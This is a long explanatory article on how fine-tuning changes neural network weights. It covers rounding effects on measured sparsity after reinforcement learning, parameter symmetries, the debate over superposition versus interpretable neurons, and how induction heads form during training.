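The spacing between stored values grows with the size of the weight, so small weights move to a new value much sooner. Near 0.001, neighbouring values are 0.0000076 apart, and two steps are enough to move a weight from one to the next. In the original count, Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight of 0.001 could move to the next stored value and still count as unchanged.

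In *The Path Not Taken* (November 2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the count with a stricter rule, treating a weight as unchanged only if its bfloat16 value was identical bit for bit. After reinforcement learning, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The gap between the two kinds of training remained, but some models had changed far more than the earlier figures suggested.

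Results for two models show how much the measured share of unchanged weights depends on the method. For DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, both with 1.5 billion parameters, Zhu and colleagues found 53.8% and 45.5% of weights unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.4% and 70.3% for the same models, using the old tolerance. The tolerance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because in bfloat16 it can only hide changes in weights smaller than about 0.002. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that only 5% of the weights in a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, are below 0.0016. Unless DeepScaleR and DeepCoder have many more small weights than that, something else must also differ between the measurements, perhaps the format in which the researchers loaded the checkpoints.

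### Nearly every weight moves

Miahi and Belilovsky had a practical reason to study the question. In large reinforcement learning systems, the machines that train the model must keep sending the new weights to the machines that generate its attempts. If few stored values change, the training machines can send much less data.

Researchers looked at the gradients directly in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the parameters had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same, mostly because of the size of the weights. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a single step is likely to change the stored value only of weights with a magnitude below roughly 0.0008, and about 95% to 98% of the weights in these models are larger.

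Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared the 32-bit master copy with the rounded copy in the same runs. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with five variants of reinforcement learning. From one transfer of weights to the next, more than 99.4% of the master weights changed in every variant, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bfloat16 values did. For one variant they also tried other number formats:

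| Number format | Weights that changed between transfers |
|---|---|
| 32-bit master copy | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16 bits, finer spacing than bfloat16) | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

The training was the same in every row, so the share of changed weights depends heavily on how change is measured. It makes little sense to say that reinforcement learning changes a certain percentage of a model's weights without naming the number format.

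These results rule out the idea that most weights receive no gradient, at least in the runs that researchers have measured this way. The 72% that seemed never to have been updated had probably changed by amounts too small to show in bfloat16. The retraining experiment also looks a little weaker. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the retrained and original models were fully identical within a tolerance of 0.0001, but for a weight near 0.02, that tolerance is smaller than the gap to the next bfloat16 value.

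There is still something to explain, because the 99% is for single steps, while the 36% to 92% is for whole training runs. Over a whole run, small steps have time to add up. In one of the runs by Zhu and colleagues, the software made 1,280 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001. A weight that moved in the same direction every time would travel about 0.0013, more than ten bfloat16 values near 0.02. If its updates went up and down at random, however, the typical distance would grow only with the square root of the number of steps:

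$$\sqrt{1280}\times 0.000001 \approx 0.000036.$$

A weight can receive an update at every one of 1,280 steps and still look untouched at the end, because its total change is too small to show in the stored checkpoint. The weights that do change there are mostly small ones or ones that training pushed consistently in one direction.

This also weakens the contrast with supervised fine-tuning, which typically uses larger learning rates. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the apparent sparsity vanished. Wu and colleagues also list exceptions to the contrast. Supervised fine-tuning left 60% of one model's weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left only 47% of another's unchanged.

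### The Three-Gate Theory

Zhu and colleagues do not think rounding alone explains the pattern, because the master copy lets small steps accumulate. They propose that three factors they call gates determine which changes become visible.

The first gate limits the size of each step. Because reinforcement learning only adjusts the probabilities of the model's own attempts, the output probabilities stay close to what they were. If the divergence between the old and new probabilities is at most $K$, then the size of the update is at most about

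$$\|\Delta\theta\| \le \sqrt{2K/\mu},$$

where $\mu$ measures how sensitive the output probabilities are in the least sensitive direction of the update. Supervised fine-tuning has no such limit built in, because it pulls the model towards text that someone else wrote.

The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained model. Zhu and colleagues argue that small steps end up in directions where the model's behaviour is not very sensitive, and away from the main singular directions. A standard theorem says that the rotation of the main directions obeys

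$$\sin\phi \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\gamma},$$

where $\|\Delta W\|$ is the most that the change can amplify any input and $\gamma$ is the gap between the singular values of the main directions and the next one down. The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest changes and makes the pattern look sparse.

The measurements fit this account fairly well. In models from the Qwen family, reinforcement learning left the singular values almost the same and rotated the main directions only slightly, while supervised fine-tuning changed both noticeably more. The researchers saw the same small rotations in models trained to use tools or to follow human preferences. The changed weights also overlapped with "principal weights" less than would be expected by chance. Principal weights are the entries that are largest when a matrix is rebuilt from only its main singular directions.

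The second gate is the least well-supported part of the theory. The theorem bounds the rotation after any small change, whatever its source, so it does not show that reinforcement learning avoids the main directions. The finding about principal weights also has a simpler explanation. These weights tend to be large, and large weights need bigger updates before their stored bfloat16 values change. Zhu and colleagues found that the changed weights were small more often than chance would predict.

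They tested the geometry directly in a 4-billion-parameter model. In one layer, they multiplied an attention matrix by a rotation and a later matrix by the matching rotation that cancels it, so the model computed exactly the same function with different weights. In another layer, they also shuffled the attention heads. After reinforcement learning, the changed positions in these two layers matched those of an ordinary run no better than chance, while the match in all the other layers remained high.

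The rotation result shows that the location of the updates depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged. Zhu and colleagues call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry determines where the updates land, but a rotation also changes which individual entries are small, and therefore which entries' changes are hidden by rounding. Comparing the 32-bit master copies before and after such a rotation would separate the two explanations much better.

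### Runs change the same places in different ways

The finding that updates occur in consistent locations is better supported than the explanation for it. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, they divided the number of positions that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. For the query matrices in one layer, the result was 0.58, compared with 0.43 for random positions. The changes formed stripes along certain rows or columns. These stripes appeared early in training and stayed in place as more weights changed.

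Mukherjee and colleagues had found something similar with their looser count. When they repeated a run with a different random seed, about 60% of the changed weights were the same, compared with 37% expected by chance. The same positions also change repeatedly within a run. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, 72% to 77% of the positions that changed in a typical matrix at the tenth transfer of weights had already changed in an earlier one. The earlier transfers together could have changed at most about 7% of the weights, so chance cannot explain this overlap. Rounding may explain part of it, because the rounded values of small weights change often.

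Two training runs can change many of the same weights by unrelated amounts and still both make a model better at mathematics, so we can't conclude from the stable positions alone that those weights hold what the model learned. Wu and colleagues took pairs of models that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning from the same starting point and calculated the cosine of the angle between their weight changes in each layer. Nearly all the values were close to zero, so the two updates were almost at right angles.

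This matters for merging models by averaging their weights. When Wu and colleagues merged two 7-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning, the merged model did worse at school mathematics than the two did on average. Merging two models trained with supervised fine-tuning produced a better one. Merging can still work after reinforcement learning, as the K2 Team merged five copies of its largest model, but it seems to depend on more than the updates being sparse.

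The 1.5-billion-parameter model can evidently learn much the same thing by changing weights other than the usual ones. Zhu and colleagues trained it with various sets of weights frozen. With ordinary training, it averaged 57.4% on four mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 53.8% when they trained only the principal half of the weights, which reinforcement learning tends to avoid, and 55.4% when they trained only the other half. Training 74% of the weights, selected according to their theory, gave 56.2%, against 55.3% for a random selection of the same size. The theory does help to choose weights, but the differences are small.

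### When the location seems to explain the behaviour

Sometimes the location of an update does look informative. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to write better lesson plans. Each plan had five activities. For each activity, the model chose among fixed options, such as how much support to give, and described its choices. A metric based on theories of learning scored every choice separately. The researchers trained the model on the highest-scoring choices, paired with descriptions from a bank of 100 stock phrases.

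The metric rose from 0.05 to 0.42 on the cases targeted for correction, but trained educators' ratings of the same plans fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. The model had learned to repeat the same options in all five activities. Of the 750 descriptions it wrote for these cases, 748 were exact copies from the phrase bank.

The researchers then looked at the weight difference from fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a lightweight method that restricts the change in each matrix to a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$. Depending on how thin these were, 75% to 93% of the update's energy was in the output projection, the model's last matrix. Its entries changed 18 to 30 times as much as those in the other layers, so the matrix's size does not explain its large share. With training examples that kept more variety between activities, that share fell to between 41% and 80%.

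The researchers conclude that training changed the model's readout and left its computation mostly alone. Their evidence fits this, and the copied phrases make it more believable. But how far a weight or a whole matrix moves is a poor guide to its importance. A small change in an early layer could have selected the options while a large change in the last matrix supplied the phrases. The model also still gave different learners different options on four of the five kinds of choice, so it was using information about the learner somewhere. The researchers trained each version only once, and they did not test the effect of removing the change in the output projection.

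### Reverting an update and keeping only that update

Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, carried out this kind of test on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned its last six image-processing layers on five classification tasks and then edited the weights in two opposite ways. Reversion sets one group of weights back to its pretrained values and leaves the rest fine-tuned. Retention keeps the fine-tuned values only for that group and sets everything else back. If $A$ is accuracy, the two scores are

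$$\text{cost of reversion} = A_{\text{tuned}} - A_{\text{reverted}}, \qquad \text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{retained}} - A_{\text{pretrained}}}{A_{\text{tuned}} - A_{\text{pretrained}}}.$$

The cost of reversion measures whether an update is necessary, and recovery measures whether it is sufficient.

In one task the model had to recognise 13 patterns in financial charts. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%, although the combined value and output matrices of the attention heads changed by only about 1% in size and their main directions hardly rotated. When the researchers reverted the updates to these matrices, accuracy stayed at 98.5%. When they kept only these updates, accuracy was 82.2%, which recovered 81% of the improvement. Keeping only the MLP updates recovered 99%. Reverting the attention updates, without the other tests, could therefore wrongly suggest that they had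 no effect.

The two percentages add up to far more than 100 because the updates overlap in what they achieve. An image classifier picks the class with the highest score, so it is correct when the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, is positive. Suppose an image has a margin of $-2$ before fine-tuning, and the attention updates add 4 and the MLP updates add 6. The fine-tuned model has a margin of 8. The margin would be 4 without the attention updates and 2 with only those updates. The answer is correct in both cases, so the attention updates are sufficient but not necessary.

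If each group added only 1.5, the result would be reversed, with each update necessary but neither sufficient. The full model would have a margin of 1 and be correct, while either group alone would leave the margin at $-0.5$. In a real network the effects do not simply add up, because later layers use the output of earlier ones, but both situations can still arise. The two tests also examine an update in different contexts, because reverting it leaves the other fine-tuned updates in place, while retaining it alone removes them.

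In the chart task, reverting the attention updates lowered the average margin from 7.6 to 6.1. The updates' contribution was hard to see in the accuracy score because the model was so far above the threshold that reverting them changed hardly any answers.

The pattern did not hold on an aircraft identification task, where the fine-tuned model reached only 74% accuracy. Reverting the attention updates lowered accuracy by 6 points, and reverting the MLP updates lowered it by nearly 13. Keeping only the attention updates recovered 43% of the improvement from fine-tuning, and keeping only the MLP updates recovered 68%. Liao and colleagues had expected the attention updates to recover no more than a quarter of the improvement on any task, but the updates recovered more than that on all five.

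They also checked whether the choice of weights mattered, by keeping the same number of randomly chosen updates in each layer. The attention updates beat every random selection in all five tasks, so the choice did matter. But the fine-tuning was spread so widely that in the chart task, random updates still recovered about 55% of the improvement in the loss, compared with 75% for the attention updates. The random selections matched the attention updates in number but not in size, so part of the attention updates' advantage might come from being larger.

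These results come from one kind of image model and one way of fine-tuning it, and language models may behave differently. The same two tests would be worth running on the tutoring model. Reverting the change in its output projection would show whether the repetition depends on that change, and keeping only that change would show whether it is enough to cause the repetition. The figure of 75% to 93% does not predict either result.

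## Why does knowing every parameter not reveal what a network computes?

It would be natural to blame the difficulty of reading a weight difference on its size. But a network with only four weights already has part of the same problem. This one has two neurons and takes a single number as its input:

$$f(x) = a_1\,\text{relu}(w_1x) + a_2\,\text{relu}(w_2x).$$

The function relu leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Here are three settings of the four weights:

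| Setting | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | What the network computes | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | the absolute value of $x$ | 0 |
| B | −10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | the absolute value of $x$ | 14.3 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | $x$ itself | 2 |

In A, the first neuron passes on positive inputs and the second makes negative inputs positive. In B, the neurons' roles are swapped, and one neuron multiplies its input by 10 and its output by 0.1, while the other does the reverse. All four weights differ from A's, by a total distance of $\sqrt{11^2+1.1^2+0.9^2+9^2} \approx 14.3$, but the output is the same for every input. C differs from A by 2 in a single weight, and its output differs from A's for every negative input. The distance between two networks' parameters is therefore not a reliable measure of how much their outputs differ.

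A and B compute the same function, but they would learn differently from the same data because each weight's effect depends on the others. Raising $w_2$ by 0.1 in B doubles the output for every positive input. In A, the same change to $w_2$ adds only 10%, and raising $w_1$ by 0.1 doubles the output instead.

A parameter's effect also depends on the input. In A, $a_2$ has no effect on the output for positive inputs, because the second neuron is off. If someone trained the network only on positive numbers, with $x$ itself as the target, A and C would both have a loss of zero, and so would every setting in between. The loss would not show that the output for −3 is 3 in one network and −3 in the other.

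### Many parameter settings, one function

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter symmetry as a transformation $\phi$ of the parameters for which

$$f_\theta(x) = f_{\phi(\theta)}(x)$$

for all inputs $x$ and all parameters $\theta$. Two symmetries turn A into B. The first, permutation, changes the order of the neurons in a layer and moves each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights along with it. The layer adds up its neurons' contributions, so the order makes no difference. A layer with 4,096 neurons has so many equivalent orders that their number is more than 13,000 digits long.

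The second symmetry is rescaling. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias (a constant added to its input) by any positive $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ leaves the network's output unchanged. This works for relu because doubling its input doubles its output. Other designs have different symmetries, such as the cancelling rotations that Zhu and colleagues applied to two attention matrices.

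According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025), symmetries explain much of the redundancy among parameter settings with equal loss. These symmetries follow from the network's design, so researchers can allow for them, for instance by reordering one network's neurons to match another's before comparing the two. This is rarely necessary between neighbouring checkpoints of a single run, because the weights move in small steps and neurons are unlikely to swap places. It matters far more when researchers compare separate runs.

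Other changes to the weights leave the output the same only when the weights have particular values. For example, if $a_2$ is zero, $w_2$ can take any value without affecting the output. Researchers call such directions in parameter space degenerate, and the local learning coefficient is one measure of how much degeneracy there is around a solution. Degenerate directions are harder to account for than symmetries because nobody can list them from the network's design alone.

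### Too many inputs to check

The parameters completely determine the function, so anyone who has them can run the network on any input and get the output. For the four-weight network, two runs are enough to work out the whole function. Its graph is a straight line on each side of zero, so its outputs at 1 and −1 determine all the others.

A language model offers no such shortcut. K2-Horizon has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so it has about $10^{54}$ possible inputs that are ten tokens long. Trying them all at a trillion runs a second would take about $10^{24}$ times the age of the universe, and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long. Researchers would like a cleverer way to get the answers from the weights than running the model, but theoretical results show that no feasible method can detect certain properties of a network from its weights.

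### Equal loss, different mechanisms

Developers can only test a network on a sample of inputs, so they can't be sure why it does well on them. In most image datasets, the background is correlated with the object, so a classifier can get the label right by recognising either one. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether the geometry of the loss distinguishes networks that use the object from those that use the background. It calls two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' losses unaffected. Randomly swapping the backgrounds affects the loss of a model that uses the background but not the loss of one that uses only the object's shape, so these two models are not mechanistically similar.

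The researchers look for a loss barrier on the straight line between two models' parameters. There is a barrier if, for some $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$L\big((1-t)\theta_1+t\theta_2\big) > (1-t)L(\theta_1)+tL(\theta_2).$$

In other words, some mixture of the two networks does worse than a weighted average of their losses.

In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of the ResNet-18 image classifier. Each of the first copy's training images contained a three-by-three-pixel box whose position indicated the correct label. The second copy trained on the same kind of images without boxes. Moving the boxes to random positions made the first model much worse and left the second unaffected. Loss rose along the straight line between the two models' parameters, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to match. But they easily found a curved path along which loss stayed low, so the two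 solutions belonged to one connected region.

Lubana and colleagues argue that if a barrier remains after allowing for symmetries, the models must be mechanistically dissimilar. A and B show why the symmetries matter. They compute the same function, but averaging their weights gives $w = (-4.5, -0.45)$ and $a = (0.55, 5.5)$, a network that outputs zero for every positive number and nearly five times the right answer for every negative one. Swapping B's neurons back before averaging helps, but the output is still about three times too large. Undoing the rescaling as well removes the barrier. Lubana and colleagues corrected only for the order of the neurons, because they consider the other symmetries unlikely to matter much for networks that ordinary training finds. Their method for matching neurons may also miss the best order and leave a barrier that a better match would remove.

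The lack of a barrier proves much less. If the loss is measured only on positive inputs, it is zero all the way from A to C, yet changing an input's sign affects one network's output and not the other's. This matters for fine-tuned models, which often have no barrier separating them from the pretrained model. Lubana and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a model relying on a misleading cue it learned earlier, even when the new data don't contain that cue.

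Their definition of a mechanism is also narrower than the one interpretability researchers usually have in mind. It covers only which properties of the input a model uses, not the steps it takes to compute the output. For example, one program might find a number's absolute value by removing any minus sign, and another by squaring the number and taking the square root. The two would count as mechanistically similar because they respond identically to every change in the input.

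### What counts as understanding

For the four-weight network, "it gives the distance from zero" is a good explanation of A. It is shorter than the list of weights, and it lets a reader predict the output for −7 without a calculation. Someone who also knows what each neuron does can predict that reversing the sign of $a_2$ will turn the network into C. Researchers want all of this for large models, but they can have one part without the others. For example, they can predict a model's outputs perfectly by running a second copy of it, but the copy doesn't explain those outputs.

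Prediction tests an explanation most severely when the inputs are unfamiliar. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong user testingthewaters suggests that an explanation of a model's behaviour should at least be more informative than reading the prompt. The user would like researchers to test their explanations on nonsense strings, prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, and puzzles whose rules appear only in the prompt. An explanation that works on ordinary web text may fail on these inputs, where surprises are most likely.

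Edits are a more practical test, but they need careful checking. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models did worse on questions about it, but most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Anyone who looked only at the test scores would have thought the edits had worked.

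### The superposition hypothesis

To explain what a network computes, researchers need parts they can describe. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many of them seem to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

For several years the leading explanation was superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied in very small networks. A network has superposition when it represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can represent three features there by placing their directions at 120 degrees to each other. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1.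 Reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so the network recovers all three values exactly. If two features are present at once, each of their readings falls to 0.5, and the network underestimates both. This works well as long as the features rarely occur together. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so higher-dimensional spaces have room for many more features.

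The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition and polysemantic neurons are different. If two features lie diagonally between two neurons, each neuron responds to both features, even though there are no more features than dimensions. Rotating the axes would separate the features perfectly.

If a network has superposition, researchers first have to separate the features mixed together in its activations. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as combinations of a few features from a much larger set. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. By contrast, the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

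### The case for legible neurons

The score comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata that argues against this line of reasoning. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped build the case for superposition. The essay describes a new version of InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are interpretable, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them legible at every size. Smaller networks had broader categories rather than packing unrelated things together. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

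The essay also revisits a circuit from 2019 that seemed to store a car feature across a set of dog neurons. Researchers had taken this as a demonstration of superposition, but Cammarata now says no later neuron uses the combination, and knows of no other published example.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, another 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Many neurons that look polysemantic seem to have gained additional meanings by association. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then also detected "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

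The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata acknowledges this and offers the number as a rough guide. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one topic or several.

Other researchers had already begun returning to neurons as the unit of analysis. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neuron-based descriptions can be as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control one grammatical behaviour.

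In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed Cammarata's essay with measurements on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Passages written using the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The researchers still found some polysemantic neurons.

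Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). Most earlier work had described neurons by the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap also looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream, and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model helps to produce the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when described by its inputs, but simple when described by its output. It has one function if that function is defined as supplying a name, and two if it is defined as recalling a fact.

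Facts were spread over many neurons, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change a lot of them before a model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented related concepts, so the facts were still readable.

### Objections and a possible compromise

*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives several objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it greatly changed the overall outlook. He also thought it stretched the word "readable" too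 far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Cammarata agreed that some readers had overstated the claims and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's objection is weaker now than it was in October, because the November measurements are much stronger evidence than a hunch. Hilton's figure is hard to check without a way to measure understanding, but it does not conflict with Cammarata's, because someone could know what 90% of the parts respond to and still understand very little of what they do together.

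The two sides are partly discussing different places in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. Linsefors also notes that one method of splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLPs than there were neurons. The stream's need for compression is clear in K2-Horizon, whose vocabulary alone has about 40 times as many tokens as the stream has numbers at each position. Linsefors's view seems the most plausible for now, although it would mean that information passes between layers in a form that neuron descriptions do not capture.

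### Would legible neurons be enough?

Each neuron in the four-weight network is easy to interpret. In both A and C, one neuron fires for positive numbers and the other for negative numbers. But A and C compute different things, so descriptions of when their neurons fire cannot distinguish them. Someone would also need to know how each neuron affects the output, which would be enough to fully explain what the four-weight network computes.

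In a large model, the neurons also have to be few enough for a person or a program to follow what they do together. The LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports a study of 23 open models that tested this. The study used the same allowance as Tigges and colleagues, a 2.9% rise in loss, and counted how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within it. In families of models without experts, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

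| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. If each of the 286,000 neurons were described in 20 words, an account of a single token would run to 5.7 million words, and it would still omit how the neurons affect each other and what the attention heads contribute. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it may widen as models grow, and the increase in neurons to describe is one way this could happen.

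The study also found that the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depend on how the neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the one expert that runs for every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share from 18% to 12%. In two other models with experts, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts the tokens. The study had not yet tested whether this also happens in the model Tigges and colleagues used.

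A 2.9% rise in loss is larger than it sounds. For GPT-4's pretraining loss, it would be about 0.026, more than a year of OpenAI's progress at the slow rate METR calculated for the period up to early 2026. The comparison is rough because the losses come from different models and different text. But it suggests that the discarded activations matter to the model's predictions, and because the loss is an average, their effect could be concentrated in a few unusual situations.

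The predictions from neuron descriptions have a similar weakness. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of a thousand, and the predictions are wrong 5% of the time whether it fires or not. In a thousand passages, they would probably flag the one where the neuron fires, along with about 50 where it doesn't. The description would still be useful, but nobody could rely on it to predict when the neuron will fire in ordinary text.

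A small number of neurons may be enough for particular purposes. Arora and colleagues identified about a hundred that could control a grammatical behaviour, though the model surely uses far more to write a sentence. In Part 2 of their work, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons for detecting harmful text. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were also about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. So legible neurons already help with some edits and predictions, even though no one has a full description of the model.

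A full description would also have to group neurons into larger units. Researchers do not agree on what those units are, and better descriptions of individual neurons would not settle the question. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong user CarolusRenniusVitellius argues that the field has not clearly defined what counts as a computation or a circuit in a network. Researchers tend to treat where one circuit ends and another begins as a detail, but this user considers it the main source of confusion.

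Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms completely. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at different levels of abstraction, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026). One reason for the urgency is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers may have to examine the activations to catch problems that no longer appear in the text.

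## Do abilities form suddenly or gradually beneath a smooth loss curve?

Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to look for the moment when an ability appears, as Trott did for ambiguous words. The loss curve doesn't help much, because it averages over everything the model is learning.

A smooth average loss is compatible with both sudden and gradual learning. Suppose a held-out text contains 100 equally common kinds of prediction, and the loss on each kind drops from 2 to 0.5 as soon as the model learns the rule behind it. If the model learns one rule every 1,000 steps, each rule lowers the average loss by 0.015, and the average falls from 2 to 0.5 over 100,000 steps. The training loss of K2-Horizon's largest model normally fluctuated by about 0.012, so a drop of 0.015 would be hard to notice. The curve would look much the same if the model slowly improved at all 100 kinds at once.

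Researchers have to measure abilities separately to find out whether they form suddenly or gradually. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) did this for 67 points of English grammar. They trained a language model on 100 million words and tested its checkpoints on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Which paper did Jason file before he read the report?" and "Which paper did Jason file the report before he read?" On 34 points the model favoured the grammatical sentences from early in training, and on 9 it did so only later. On the other 24 it came to favour the ungrammatical sentences early and still favoured them late in training. The test itself may have caused some of those errors, because many of its sentences are odd and some of the ungrammatical ones contain more common word pairs than their grammatical counterparts.

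The timing of these changes is uncertain. Manna and colleagues used two statistical methods to find the step at which the model began to tell the sentences apart. For the 9 late points, the two methods put this step at 20,367 and 6,994 on average, in a run of 30,800 steps.

### Induction heads

The best-known sudden change in language models involves predicting repeated text. If a text contains a token A followed by B, and A appears again, B is a good guess for the next token. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied the attention heads that predict B in this way, which they call induction heads.

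The circuit needs two heads in different layers. A head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of B also records that A came before it. When A appears again, the induction head's query matches the key at B's position, and the head raises the score of B as the next token. This works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues tested for it with repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary text would not help.

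They also measured how much a model benefits from earlier text in general, an ability known as in-context learning. Their score is

$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{500} - L_{50},$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss at the $n$th token of a passage. By token 500 the model has more text to draw on, so the better it uses that text, the further the score falls below zero.

In models with more than one layer, the loss at position 500 was less than 0.15 below the loss at position 50 until training had reached about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens the difference was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss showed a small bump. One-layer models, which cannot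 form the two-layer circuit that induction heads need, showed none of these changes.

Researchers often call a rapid qualitative change like this a phase transition, by analogy with melting ice. The change improved some predictions and worsened others. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which the text repeats, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

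The change is sudden only relative to the whole run. It happened while the amount of training data processed doubled, which took perhaps 1% to 2% of training for the large models in the study. If K2-Horizon's largest model went through the change at the same point, it would take about a hundredth of the interval between two of the model's public checkpoints.

The matching dates do not prove that induction heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make the heads easier to form. They let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one:

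$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $k_j$ is the key at position $j$ and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. A single head could now find the token that had followed A without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

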